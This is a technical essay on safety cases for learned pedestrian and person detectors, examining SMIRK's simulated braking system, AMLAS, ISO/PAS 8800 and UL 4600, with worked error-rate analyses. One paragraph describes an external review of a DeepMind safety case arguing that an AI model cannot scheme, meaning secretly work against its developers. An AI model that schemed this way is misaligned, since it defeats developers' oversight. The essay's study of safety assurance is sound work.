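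AMLAS doesn't specify how low a miss rate has to be. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics for the requirements as an open question.

### What SMIRK does

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that exists only in a driving simulator and warns against using it in a real vehicle. The system's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daytime weather, with clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 kilometres an hour.

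A radar looks for objects ahead. If the car is on course to hit one within 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera picture to YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detection network. If YOLOv5 reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data. A set of rules then rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes every step.

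This design follows from a workshop in which the team compared two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a "ghost" can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking, so a flag from it cancels the stop, whereas a flag from a runtime monitor in the robot cell would trigger one. Because the anomaly detector checks only what YOLOv5 has reported, it can never recover a missed pedestrian, and it adds a miss each time it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian.

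### Where the numerical requirements came from

Within 80 metres, the component must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%, produce at most one false detection per 1,000 pictures, and place people within 50 centimetres of their true position. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive pictures, it must miss a pedestrian at most once. It must also process 10 pictures per second.

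Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues' work on crossings. The requirement on sequences improves on the earlier limit of 1 missed frame in 5 by also capping how often the component may exceed it.

The 93% comes from an illustrative performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could achieve it and that the simulated car then braked properly, but they did not derive it, or the 7%, from a tolerable rate of collisions. Such figures can be far from what a tolerable failure rate requires. In the robot cell, a detector that missed people in 7% of frames, independently from frame to frame, would let the arm fail to stop about once every 580 hours, against a target of once every million hours.

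### Eight simulated people

All the data comes from the simulator, whose catalogue had eight suitable human figures. Each figure made the same 616 scripted movements, which varied in speed, angle, distance and side of the road. The team also sent five simple shapes across the road to provoke false detections. The simulator records which pixels belong to the figure, so the team didn't have to label the images by hand.

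The team trained YOLOv5 on three figures (a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual), with a cylinder as an example of a non-human object. The internal test data had two other adults, a sphere and a cone. The verification data had 208,884 pictures, which showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers from a partner company that had not helped to develop the network ran the verification.

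Keeping the figures separate was a good decision, but the verification figures follow the same scripts under the same sky, so only their appearance is new. The guidance calls for a harder test, with rare combinations of difficult conditions from inside the ODD.

### What the tests found

The verification results cover the detector alone and the detector with the anomaly detector:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
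|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and in the braking tests the slowest picture took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time available.

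The top row's score is a percentage of all pictures, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%. The bottom row uses a limit of 3%, but the written requirement is 99% of sequences, which allows only 1%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The human detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly detector. In the internal test, the anomaly detector removed 431 false detections and only 20 correct ones within 80 metres. But on the verification data it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one.

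Borg and colleagues also report results for separate groups of pictures, which they call slices:

| Slice of the verification data | Pictures with a pedestrian | Missed by the detector | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Anyone within 50 m | 86,856 | 165 | 2,927 |
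| Anyone partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The detector's misses of the child were mostly beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. The last row is more worrying for a robot cell, because the detector missed 16% of people who were just entering or leaving the picture. A person at the edge of the danger zone may be in that position if the camera's view ends there.

The construction worker's row is labelled "male pedestrians" in the published results, but he is the only man in the verification data. The anomaly detector rejected 2,546 correct detections of him, 92% of all the correct detections it rejected. The likely reason is his clothing, since the human figures in the training data wore casual and business clothes.

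All of these rejections happened within 50 metres. Each figure appears within that distance in about 29,000 pictures, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of them, above its own limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, which they treated as the most troublesome slice, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres. They concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. Their log of expected errors covers children at a distance, people partly outside the picture and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker.

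Rejecting 9% of pictures could have a worse effect in use than that figure suggests, because SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the anomaly detector rejects the construction worker in the first picture it checks, the car will not brake for him, however clear the later pictures are. When the car and the worker approach each other at less than 45 kilometres an hour, the first check takes place within 50 metres. If the detector rejected 9% of those first pictures, about 1 in 11 such encounters would end without braking.

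The tests of the whole braking system did not reveal this. The team chose 25 scenarios with a pedestrian from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked every time. In the original 25 runs it avoided 23 collisions, and in the other two the pedestrian was too close to avoid when the run began. In one of those, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second and had hardly slowed when it hit the pedestrian. Only eight of the 50 runs included the construction worker, and a system that failed to brake for him 1 time in 11 would have about an even chance of passing all eight.

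### Measurement, judgement and the simulator

The top claim of SMIRK's safety case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The argument splits into one part about developing the component and one about deploying it, and refers to 34 documents and data sets. Its main claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|
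| The requirements are the right ones | a hazard workshop and a formal inspection by the project partners | judgement |
| The numerical limits are strict enough | earlier publications, a feasibility study and the braking tests | judgement |
| The data covers the ODD | code reviews, and counts of distances, positions and types of pedestrian | judgement and the simulator |
| The labels are correct | the simulator's own record of each figure | the simulator |
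| The network meets the limits | separate verification on 208,884 pictures | measurement, inside the simulator |
| The test platform matches the place of use | SMIRK runs only in the simulator | the simulator |
| The car responds safely to errors | the anomaly detector, and a driver who can still brake | judgement about the driver |

The measurements behind the claim about data can look stronger than they are. As a check on balance, the team compared children's share of the data set, 12.5%, with their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but every child in the data set is the same boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. Similarly, the 208,884 pictures are a large sample for measuring a rate on these three pedestrian figures, but they give little basis for predicting how SMIRK would handle a fourth.

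The final claim depends on a human driver, who isn't in the simulator. When the anomaly detector rejects an image, the argument assumes it is safe to leave the driver in control. This is reasonable for a driver assistance system, but nobody tested whether a driver would notice the pedestrian in time.

### Before it could apply to a road or a factory

Borg and colleagues rightly expect the data and deployment stages to change the most if SMIRK is adapted for real vehicles, but the requirements, which they expect to carry over, would also have to change. The developers would need to derive them from a tolerable rate of dangerous failures, as for the robot cell. If they kept the limit of 7%, perfect results at every later stage would still not show that the machine was safe.

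The data would have to include many real people and real backgrounds. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone has scripted it, so SMIRK's rate of false detections measures how it handles spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids, and gives very little evidence of how it would handle dogs, road signs or bushes. Borg and colleagues give all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes another, simpler one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The sensors would need tests on a real vehicle, and the Python software would need a rewrite in a language more suitable for safety-critical work.

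In the robot cell, the ODD would also have to cover several people at once, people who crouch or lie on the floor, and people partly hidden by equipment. No object hides a pedestrian in SMIRK's data, because nothing else stands on the road. In its results, "occluded" means that the person is cut off by the edge of the picture.

The anomaly detector would need the biggest change. In the robot cell, a strange-looking person should stop the arm, so SMIRK's rejections of the construction worker would cause false stops instead of misses.

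### Later safety cases

No later public safety case for a learned person detector seems as complete as SMIRK's. Paterson and colleagues list other uses of AMLAS, including a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, but neither detects people in the path of a machine.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes an argument for the object detector of a self-parking car. The argument uses similar templates and has a formal structure, so a computer can calculate a confidence value for it from evidence about the network and its surroundings. That could help developers keep a safety case up to date. But the calculation treats the requirements as given, so it would not reveal that a limit had been taken from an example.

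In Germany, the safe.trAIn project worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer. Its method starts from the known weaknesses of AI, whereas AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the machine. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to a network that marks the track in camera images, not one that detects people. Developers split each concern, such as inaccurate labels or problems with synthetic data, into goals and turn those into requirements they can check. The method would have suited SMIRK well, because it would have required a separate claim and evidence for the gap between the simulator and the real world. A safe.trAIn presentation (2025) lists the lack of a safety standard for AI perception in rail as one of the obstacles to assessment.

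A related German project narrows the task instead. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes two prototype trains that drive themselves to and from sidings without passengers, at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The signalling system keeps trains apart, so the object detection doesn't have to look for other trains. SMIRK's developers also chose a small ODD. A train operator can enforce such limits, but nobody can ensure that a country road has only one pedestrian.

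Agriculture has a test procedure but apparently no published safety case. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), from a British network on the regulation of farm robots, sets out live trials in fields and greenhouses. An outside observer marks each of the robot's responses to people and common obstacles as correct or incorrect, and the robot must pass before its stopping is tested. The results could serve as evidence in the verification stage, though a small number of trials can support only limited conclusions. Mining companies use large driverless vehicles around workers but don't seem to have published a safety case for a learned person detector either.

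The templates may also not suit newer kinds of AI. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) finds that the earlier work, including SMIRK, is hard to apply to driving models that combine camera pictures with written instructions.

### How reviewers find flaws in the argument

Reviewers missed the problem with the construction worker in several kinds of review. Early in the project, before the test results existed, the partners carried out two formal inspections covering the requirements and the data specification. Reviewers read a document alone, then met to compare what they had found. The finished safety case went through workshops and the peer review of the paper. Some clerical errors also remained. One table gives 2,927 misses within 50 metres and another gives 2,972, but only 2,927 fits the other figures.

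Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can also estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed. Borg and colleagues used it to estimate how much work remained after their inspections. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so presumably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to spot, for the same reason that two detectors share more misses than independence predicts.

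*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how outsiders can work through the argument in a very different safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI model is incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The reviewers first checked the argument against the rules of the claims, arguments and evidence notation, and found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing side claims and unresolved doubts. Two of them then took one branch each, questioned the logic of every element, and criticised each other's work. They listed the defeaters they found, or reasons why a claim might fail, and marked them on the argument.

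The check of form would probably have caught SMIRK's two versions of the limit on sequences. Finding the problem with the construction worker requires the slower method, because a reviewer has to ask whether the claim "the component misses at most 7%" holds for each kind of pedestrian and work out the answer from several tables.

Many people who write safety cases don't record such doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of papers from 2004 to 2024, which often found partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters. The researchers had only six safety arguments to study, including their own work on small drones. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a possible defeater, and people who have spent two years building a system are unlikely to be the best judges of their own bias.

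*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each doubt, with fields for what it affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how the team will deal with it. A card for SMIRK could name the 7% limit as the affected claim, the anomaly detector as the location, and clothing unlike that in the training data as the trigger. The remedy might be to add more varied clothing to that data, and the remaining risk would be any clothing the team had still left out. To complete the card, someone would have had to decide whether the system was acceptable with this weakness.

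AI systems can also propose defeaters, but somebody has to judge their quality. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 that an AI wrote for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control (317 elements) and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN (506 elements). Human reviewers gave each part of a defeater 0 points if missing, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. The distinction between 1 and 2 matters most for person detectors. "The training data may not be representative" is true of all of them and easy to dismiss, whereas "the anomaly detector rejects the construction worker in 9% of nearby pictures" identifies a problem the developers can fix.

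## What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in production road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Both come from standards bodies, but like AMLAS, which is university guidance, neither sets a maximum miss rate. Both require the manufacturer to explain why its own limits are strict enough, and the value of this requirement depends on how closely the assessor examines the explanation.

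### ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, and deals mainly with machine learning. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

Carmakers already had two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or the technology has limits. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a vehicle as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Nobody can write down that intention in full for a network that recognises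 people, so ISO 26262 alone is not enough for one.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that learn from data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses a network that estimates a car's battery charge to show which standard applies to which component. The trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary software that prepares its inputs comes under ISO 26262, even though both belong to the same AI system. ISO 21448 does not apply because the system has no complex sensors.

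A pedestrian detector needs all three documents. ISO 26262 covers the camera's electronics, the computer and the brakes. ISO 21448 covers how the car behaves in situations such as someone crouching behind a parked van. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the neural network and its data.

Before ISO/PAS 8800 applies, vehicle engineers analyse the hazards under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, and give the AI developers a set of safety requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. This has not been done for cars that drive themselves but expect the driver to take over on request. The criticism is serious because a mistake in this step carries through all the later ones. In the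 open robot cell, this step turns one dangerous failure per million hours into 2 missed entries in 10 million.

### What developers have to produce

The AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 is iterative. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers first draft the safety argument and the AI safety requirements, then manage the data and build the model. They return to the requirements whenever tests or experience on the road expose a weakness. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that developers therefore work on the argument throughout the system's life. At least one other published process leaves the argument until just before release, when developers have only the evidence they happened to collect.

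Richard Hawkins, who also worked on AMLAS, wrote *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025) for BSI. The guide lists what each phase must produce. Factories are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, but Kurzidem and colleagues used it for their prototype robot cell, and the outputs it requires carry over fairly easily to the open cell.

| Product | What it has to contain | In the open robot cell |
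|---|---|---|
| Input space definition | the operational design domain (ODD) and the format of the sensor data | lighting, clothing and walking speeds; the cameras' resolution and frame rate |
| AI safety requirements | limits that each trace back to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of failure | report a person within 0.3 seconds, failing in fewer than 2 of 10 million entries |
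| Known insufficiencies | the conditions in which the system falls short | people partly hidden by pallets |
| Data sets | requirements on the data, an analysis of its gaps, and evidence for each step of its preparation | pictures from ceiling height, including wheelchair users |
| Verification and validation reports | tests of the component alone and in the whole system, each with a pass/fail criterion | recorded and staged entries |
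| Assurance argument | claims about the AI system, linked to all of the above | the sub-claims about the detector |

The list of known insufficiencies is the most useful of these for a person detector. Developers have to tell the vehicle's engineers if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them in only part of its input space. The engineers can then add a second sensor, lower the speed or narrow the ODD. Without such a report, they would design the rest of the machine as if the detector met all its requirements.

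ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on monitoring in use, which covers field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and countermeasures when the risk on the road is higher than expected. If developers retrain the network as a countermeasure, they have to validate it and have it approved again before it goes back into the cars.

ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building a safety argument specific to each project, but it does not specify how low the remaining risk must be. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product.

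### The stop-sign example

Hawkins works through the lifecycle once for a network that detects road signs for a self-driving car, using stop signs to show how the requirements are derived. An analysis under ISO 26262 sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs the car encounters in the same distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures, but if the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and encounters 200, the limit is 1 in 200.

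The car sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many detections the decision software needs, and how far from the sign. That depends on the car's top speed and on its braking on a bad road. The result is three requirements on the network:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
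- Where there is no stop sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres would suit a town or a slow country road. If the car needs 1.5 seconds to detect the sign and react, and brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within 80 metres from about 64 kilometres an hour. Hawkins says the distance must be based on assumptions about speed and braking but does not state those used for this figure, so a reader cannot tell when it stops being valid.

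The 95% requirement has the same weakness as every per-frame limit, because a network could meet it while missing 1 in 20 stop signs in every frame in which they appear and always detecting the rest. With 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the car would drive past ten of them, ten times the limit in the example above.

The wording of the false-detection limit is ambiguous. It probably means that the network must report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames that don't contain one. At 10 frames per second, that still allows a false detection every ten seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision software waits for several detections or checks them against a map. But a developer could also read the limit as banning only false detections with more than 99% confidence, so that one at 98% would be acceptable.

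Hawkins next translates all three requirements into a target that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A network can reach 0.90 while breaking the first requirement. Suppose it finds 90% of the signs in the test pictures, never finds the other 10%, and makes no false detections. Its precision is perfect up to a recall of 90%, so the area under the curve is 0.90 and it passes, even though it detects signs in only 90% of frames instead of the required 95%. Hawkins says that developers must justify the 0.90 against all three requirements, and he describes how they could check it against the position limit, but he does not work out how it relates to the 95%.

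The network also has to reach 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of concealment and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every one that can occur. Hawkins starts from about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of sign, which averages roughly 1,200 per type, fewer than the number of combinations. The developers in his example make up for a shortage of pictures in heavy rain with synthetic ones, some made by generative AI, and check a random sample for realism.

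The pictures come from German roads, but the car drives in Britain. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use and confirm that the cameras are comparable. These checks don't account for the position of the signs, which are mostly on the driver's right in Germany and left in Britain.

For verification, people who were not involved in development assemble a separate data set with extreme and combined conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The network must cope with fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen network keeps its 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the testers' scale. This limit is a known insufficiency, and Hawkins suggests that the developers might renegotiate the requirements so that the car drives only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a way to measure fog on that scale, or an equivalent one, while driving.

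### When the object is a person

Stop signs are among the easiest safety-critical objects for a car to recognise because they stand still, regulations fix their shape and colour, and a map can list their locations. Hawkins suggests using the car's GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is at a given place, which would help to reject false detections. A map can't list where people are, so it can't help to reject false detections of people or to find the people the network misses.

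The limits on the network also need rethinking, because Hawkins's first requirement covers signs on the car's planned path, and a person beside the path can walk into it. At 64 kilometres an hour, a car covers 80 metres in 4.5 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 7 metres in that time, so the detector has to find people up to 7 metres to either side of the path, and the software has to predict where they are going. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman, but the software failed to predict where she was going.

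Someone may also first come into view 15 metres ahead, from behind a van. A requirement on all frames within 80 metres gives a miss at 75 metres the same weight as a miss at 15. For people, the time limit has to start when they come into view, just as the robot cell's 0.3-second limit starts at the edge of the danger zone.

An error of 1.2 metres in a sign's position rarely matters unless the sign belongs to a neighbouring lane. The same error in a person's position can determine whether the system places them on the pavement or in the car's path, and Gauerhof and colleagues allowed only 50 centimetres. In the robot cell, allowing for a 1.2-metre error would raise the smallest separation distance from 1.44 to 2.64 metres.

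The 95% figure would be far too low for the robot cell, where missing 5% of frames means a dangerous failure every 1,600 hours even if the misses are independent. A false-detection rate of 1% per frame would produce 360 false reports an hour. Cars have more time, because a pedestrian in plain view appears in dozens of frames before the car has to brake. But a car that overlooks somebody standing in its path hits them, whereas a driver who overlooks a stop sign usually doesn't crash.

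The requirements on data change most. Hawkins can ask for an equal number of pictures of every sign in the British regulations because the regulations list them all, but no such list exists for people. Developers have to decide which differences matter, such as age, posture, clothing, wheelchair use and what people carry, and defend that choice in the safety case. Average precision for "person" would not show whether they chose well, for the reason Madala gave about a pedestrian detector with 95% accuracy.

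### UL 4600 and its lists

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body now called UL Standards & Engagement, began work on UL 4600 after the collision in Tempe. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of an event a month after the collision, where the head of the safety company Edge Case Research spoke. Philip Koopman, the company's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. Uber's self-driving division sat on the panel that approved the first edition, published on 1 April 2020.

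The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), dated 17 March 2023. It added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In 2020 the publisher expected to update the standard about once a year, but no newer edition has followed in more than three and a half years. In that time, driverless taxis went from trials to hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

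UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, along with the maps, remote services, maintenance and infrastructure its safety depends on. It assumes that nobody supervises the driving. The scope published by UL (2023) excludes safety-case credit for a human driver, safety supervisor or remote operator who drives or monitors the driving. SMIRK's argument leaves the driver to brake when the anomaly detector rejects a picture, so it would lose its final safeguard if somebody reused it for a driverless car. UL also intends the standard for autonomous machines in mining and agriculture, but a standard about vehicles is a poor fit for a fixed robot arm.

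UL 4600 requires a safety case made up of claims, argument and evidence, and most of the standard lists matters the case has to address. Each numbered clause is a requirement with "prompt elements" under it, which are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, or marked as pitfalls. Koopman described these elements to Mobility Engineering Technology as a list of all the things a team might not have thought of, from lightning striking a moving car to spotting black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. A manufacturer can skip what does not apply to its vehicle. The standard does not require particular sensors, such as lidar.

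A manufacturer can also exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but then it has to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a journey, so the manufacturer has to show in its safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough for their risk to be acceptable. The developers of Hawkins's car would have to make the same argument if they excluded thick fog.

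In the robot cell, the same rule would apply to people who run. The ODD excludes them, so the safety case would need evidence that barriers or some other measure protect them.

### What it asks about perception and about people

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to support their claims about sensing, perception and machine learning with evidence. UL lists the effects of biased or incomplete training data, and of inaccurate simulation models, among the subjects a safety case must cover. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the perception clauses in the voting draft, which UL (2019) made public and which the first edition follows closely. Under the draft, a manufacturer claiming that perception works acceptably must report at least the false-negative and false-positive rates. The draft prescribes no test method and no limit for either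 rate. The 2022 edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

Reporting both rates is a sensible minimum, but a manufacturer could still report them per frame, averaged over everyone in the test set. For SMIRK, the reported miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres would have been 3.2%, which hides the 9% miss rate for the construction worker.

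The standard covers pedestrians both as people the vehicle can harm and as people whose behaviour can add to the risk. One of UL's examples is a fire in a city street, with a crowd spilling onto the road, hoses and debris everywhere, and injured people calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable if the vehicle meets such a scene, but the vehicle need not drive through it successfully.

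UL 4600 leaves ethical questions about acceptable risk out of scope, and a vehicle can look safe on average while being more dangerous for some people. Koopman (2024) argues for a separate constraint that no group's risk should rise, and says that children, disabled pedestrians and cyclists deserve extra effort. A new version of a detector that misses half as many adults but twice as many children would violate this constraint, even if its average performance improves.

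Koopman and Widen describe a case that a miss rate would not have covered. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her as well. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her, started to pull over, and dragged her beneath it. Any engineer who asked where a person might be after a collision could have foreseen this, though the company tried to present it as a freak event. The same question applies to a robot arm that restarts while somebody lies below the cameras' view. The prompt lists are meant to make teams ask such questions.

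### Safety performance indicators

Assumptions in a safety case may turn out to be false after release, so UL 4600 requires manufacturers to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and if the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. According to Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard to the American mining sector, the indicators are meant to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data looks as expected.

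*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the clauses in detail. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a backup. A manufacturer may not rely on lagging indicators alone. The manufacturer must also record which software version each measurement belongs to, and consider at each software update whether the indicators need changing.

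For the robot cell, a useful leading indicator is the number of entries at which the scanner stopped the arm but the detector had reported nobody. Because the scanner stops the arm, these misses can be counted without anyone being hurt. Suppose the safety case claims that the detector misses at most 1 entry in 1,000. At about 3,650 entries a month, a detector at that limit would miss about 3.7. If the alarm threshold is nine misses in a month, that detector would reach it by chance about once in six and a half years, while a detector whose miss rate had tripled would reach it in roughly three months out of four.

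The threshold catches a worsening detector quickly enough in one cell but possibly not in many. Suppose both devices miss 5 entries in a million, as in the pallet example, and a software update triples both that rate and the detector's own miss rate. A single cell would then fail to stop for someone about once every 13,000 hours, and a monthly check would very likely come before the first failure. Across 1,000 cells with the same update, a dangerous failure would occur about every 13 hours, and a manufacturer that reviewed the figures monthly might not find out until after more than 50 of them. Pooling the data from all the cells would solve this, because the combined count of detector misses would rise from about 5 an hour to 15, which would be obvious within a few hours.

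Ratiu and colleagues look for ways the whole scheme can fail. The most important is that an indicator can show that a claim is false but never that it is true. The scanner indicator does not count people whom both devices miss, so if only those misses tripled, it would not change. There may also be too little time between a warning and an injury, or engineers may not find the cause.

They propose monitoring the indicators too, for example by counting incidents that no indicator had predicted. In the cell, any contact with the arm, or any near miss that a worker reports, would count as evidence against both the detector and the set of indicators. After one such incident, the manufacturer should add an indicator, such as a regular review of video from a camera that neither device uses.

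After a warning, the manufacturer can reduce speed, restrict where the vehicles drive, ground the fleet, or change the software or the training data. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers this in its clause on operation, but UL 4600 ties each measurement to a claim more specifically. This link makes it harder to collect data for years without deciding which results would be cause for concern.

### Who checks the safety case

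To conform with UL 4600, the development team assesses its own safety case in technical depth, and an independent assessor then examines it. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, says the assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor need not come from outside the company, but Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that he encourages companies to use an outside body.

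A company that conforms to UL 4600 receives no certificate and doesn't have to announce its conformance. The assessment report states how far the safety case meets the standard's requirements, and the company can keep the case itself secret. Using the standard is voluntary. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the United States has no mandatory federal rules specifically for driverless vehicles, though some states have their own requirements.

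### The two documents side by side

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the AI parts of series-production road vehicles, with or without a driver | whole vehicles that drive without human supervision, plus the services they depend on |
| Who decides what is safe enough | the vehicle's engineers, who hand the AI developers their requirements | whoever writes the safety case |
| Numbers | none for the remaining risk, though developers must set measurable requirements | no pass/fail limits and no acceptable level of risk, though perception claims need both error rates |
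| What an assessor can reject | a requirement without a source or a justification, a test without a pass/fail criterion, a known weakness that nobody reported | an unargued exclusion from the ODD, lagging indicators alone, reliance on a human driver, a missing error rate |

Under both ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, the manufacturer ends up judging its own risk. The standards that ISO/PAS 8800 extends define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable as unacceptable under society's moral concepts, but the manufacturer's engineers apply that definition. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if its risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, which leaves considerable latitude to whoever writes the case.

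UL 4600 is stricter about which risks and harms the manufacturer has to count. Koopman and Widen note that carmakers using ISO 26262 usually judge each hazard separately and consider the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of all hazards. If twenty hazards each just meet a limit, the vehicle's total risk is twenty times that limit. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and harm to animals.

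Manufacturers of driverless cars can combine UL 4600 with ISO 5083. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) do this in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, arguing that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for cars that drive themselves. UL 4600 provides the structure of claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, with guidance on tools and safety culture. ISO 5083 covers how to design, verify and validate the driving system in layers, with risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after release.

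ISO/PAS 8800 fits into the same scheme, because an annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies it to automated driving. A manufacturer could set its risk criteria with ISO/TS 5083, develop the pedestrian detector with ISO/PAS 8800 and check the complete case against UL 4600. This division makes sense, but somebody still has to convert the criterion for the vehicle into a limit on missed pedestrians. Errors are easiest to make and hardest for an assessor to notice in that step, because the criterion and the limit belong to different documents.

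### A thorough file with a weak argument

Critics of this kind of standard worry that a manufacturer can complete every item and still make a poor safety argument. The stop-sign example is a fair test of that worry, since it was written to show the method at its best. A developer could adopt the 0.90 figure, train a network that always misses the same 10% of the signs, and file a verification report showing that it passed. Every requirement would trace to another and every data set would be documented. The assessor could still object, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires a justification that the refined requirement achieves the original one. But the assessor has to check the reasoning in that justification to catch the problem, because the file would pass if they only confirmed that a justification was there.

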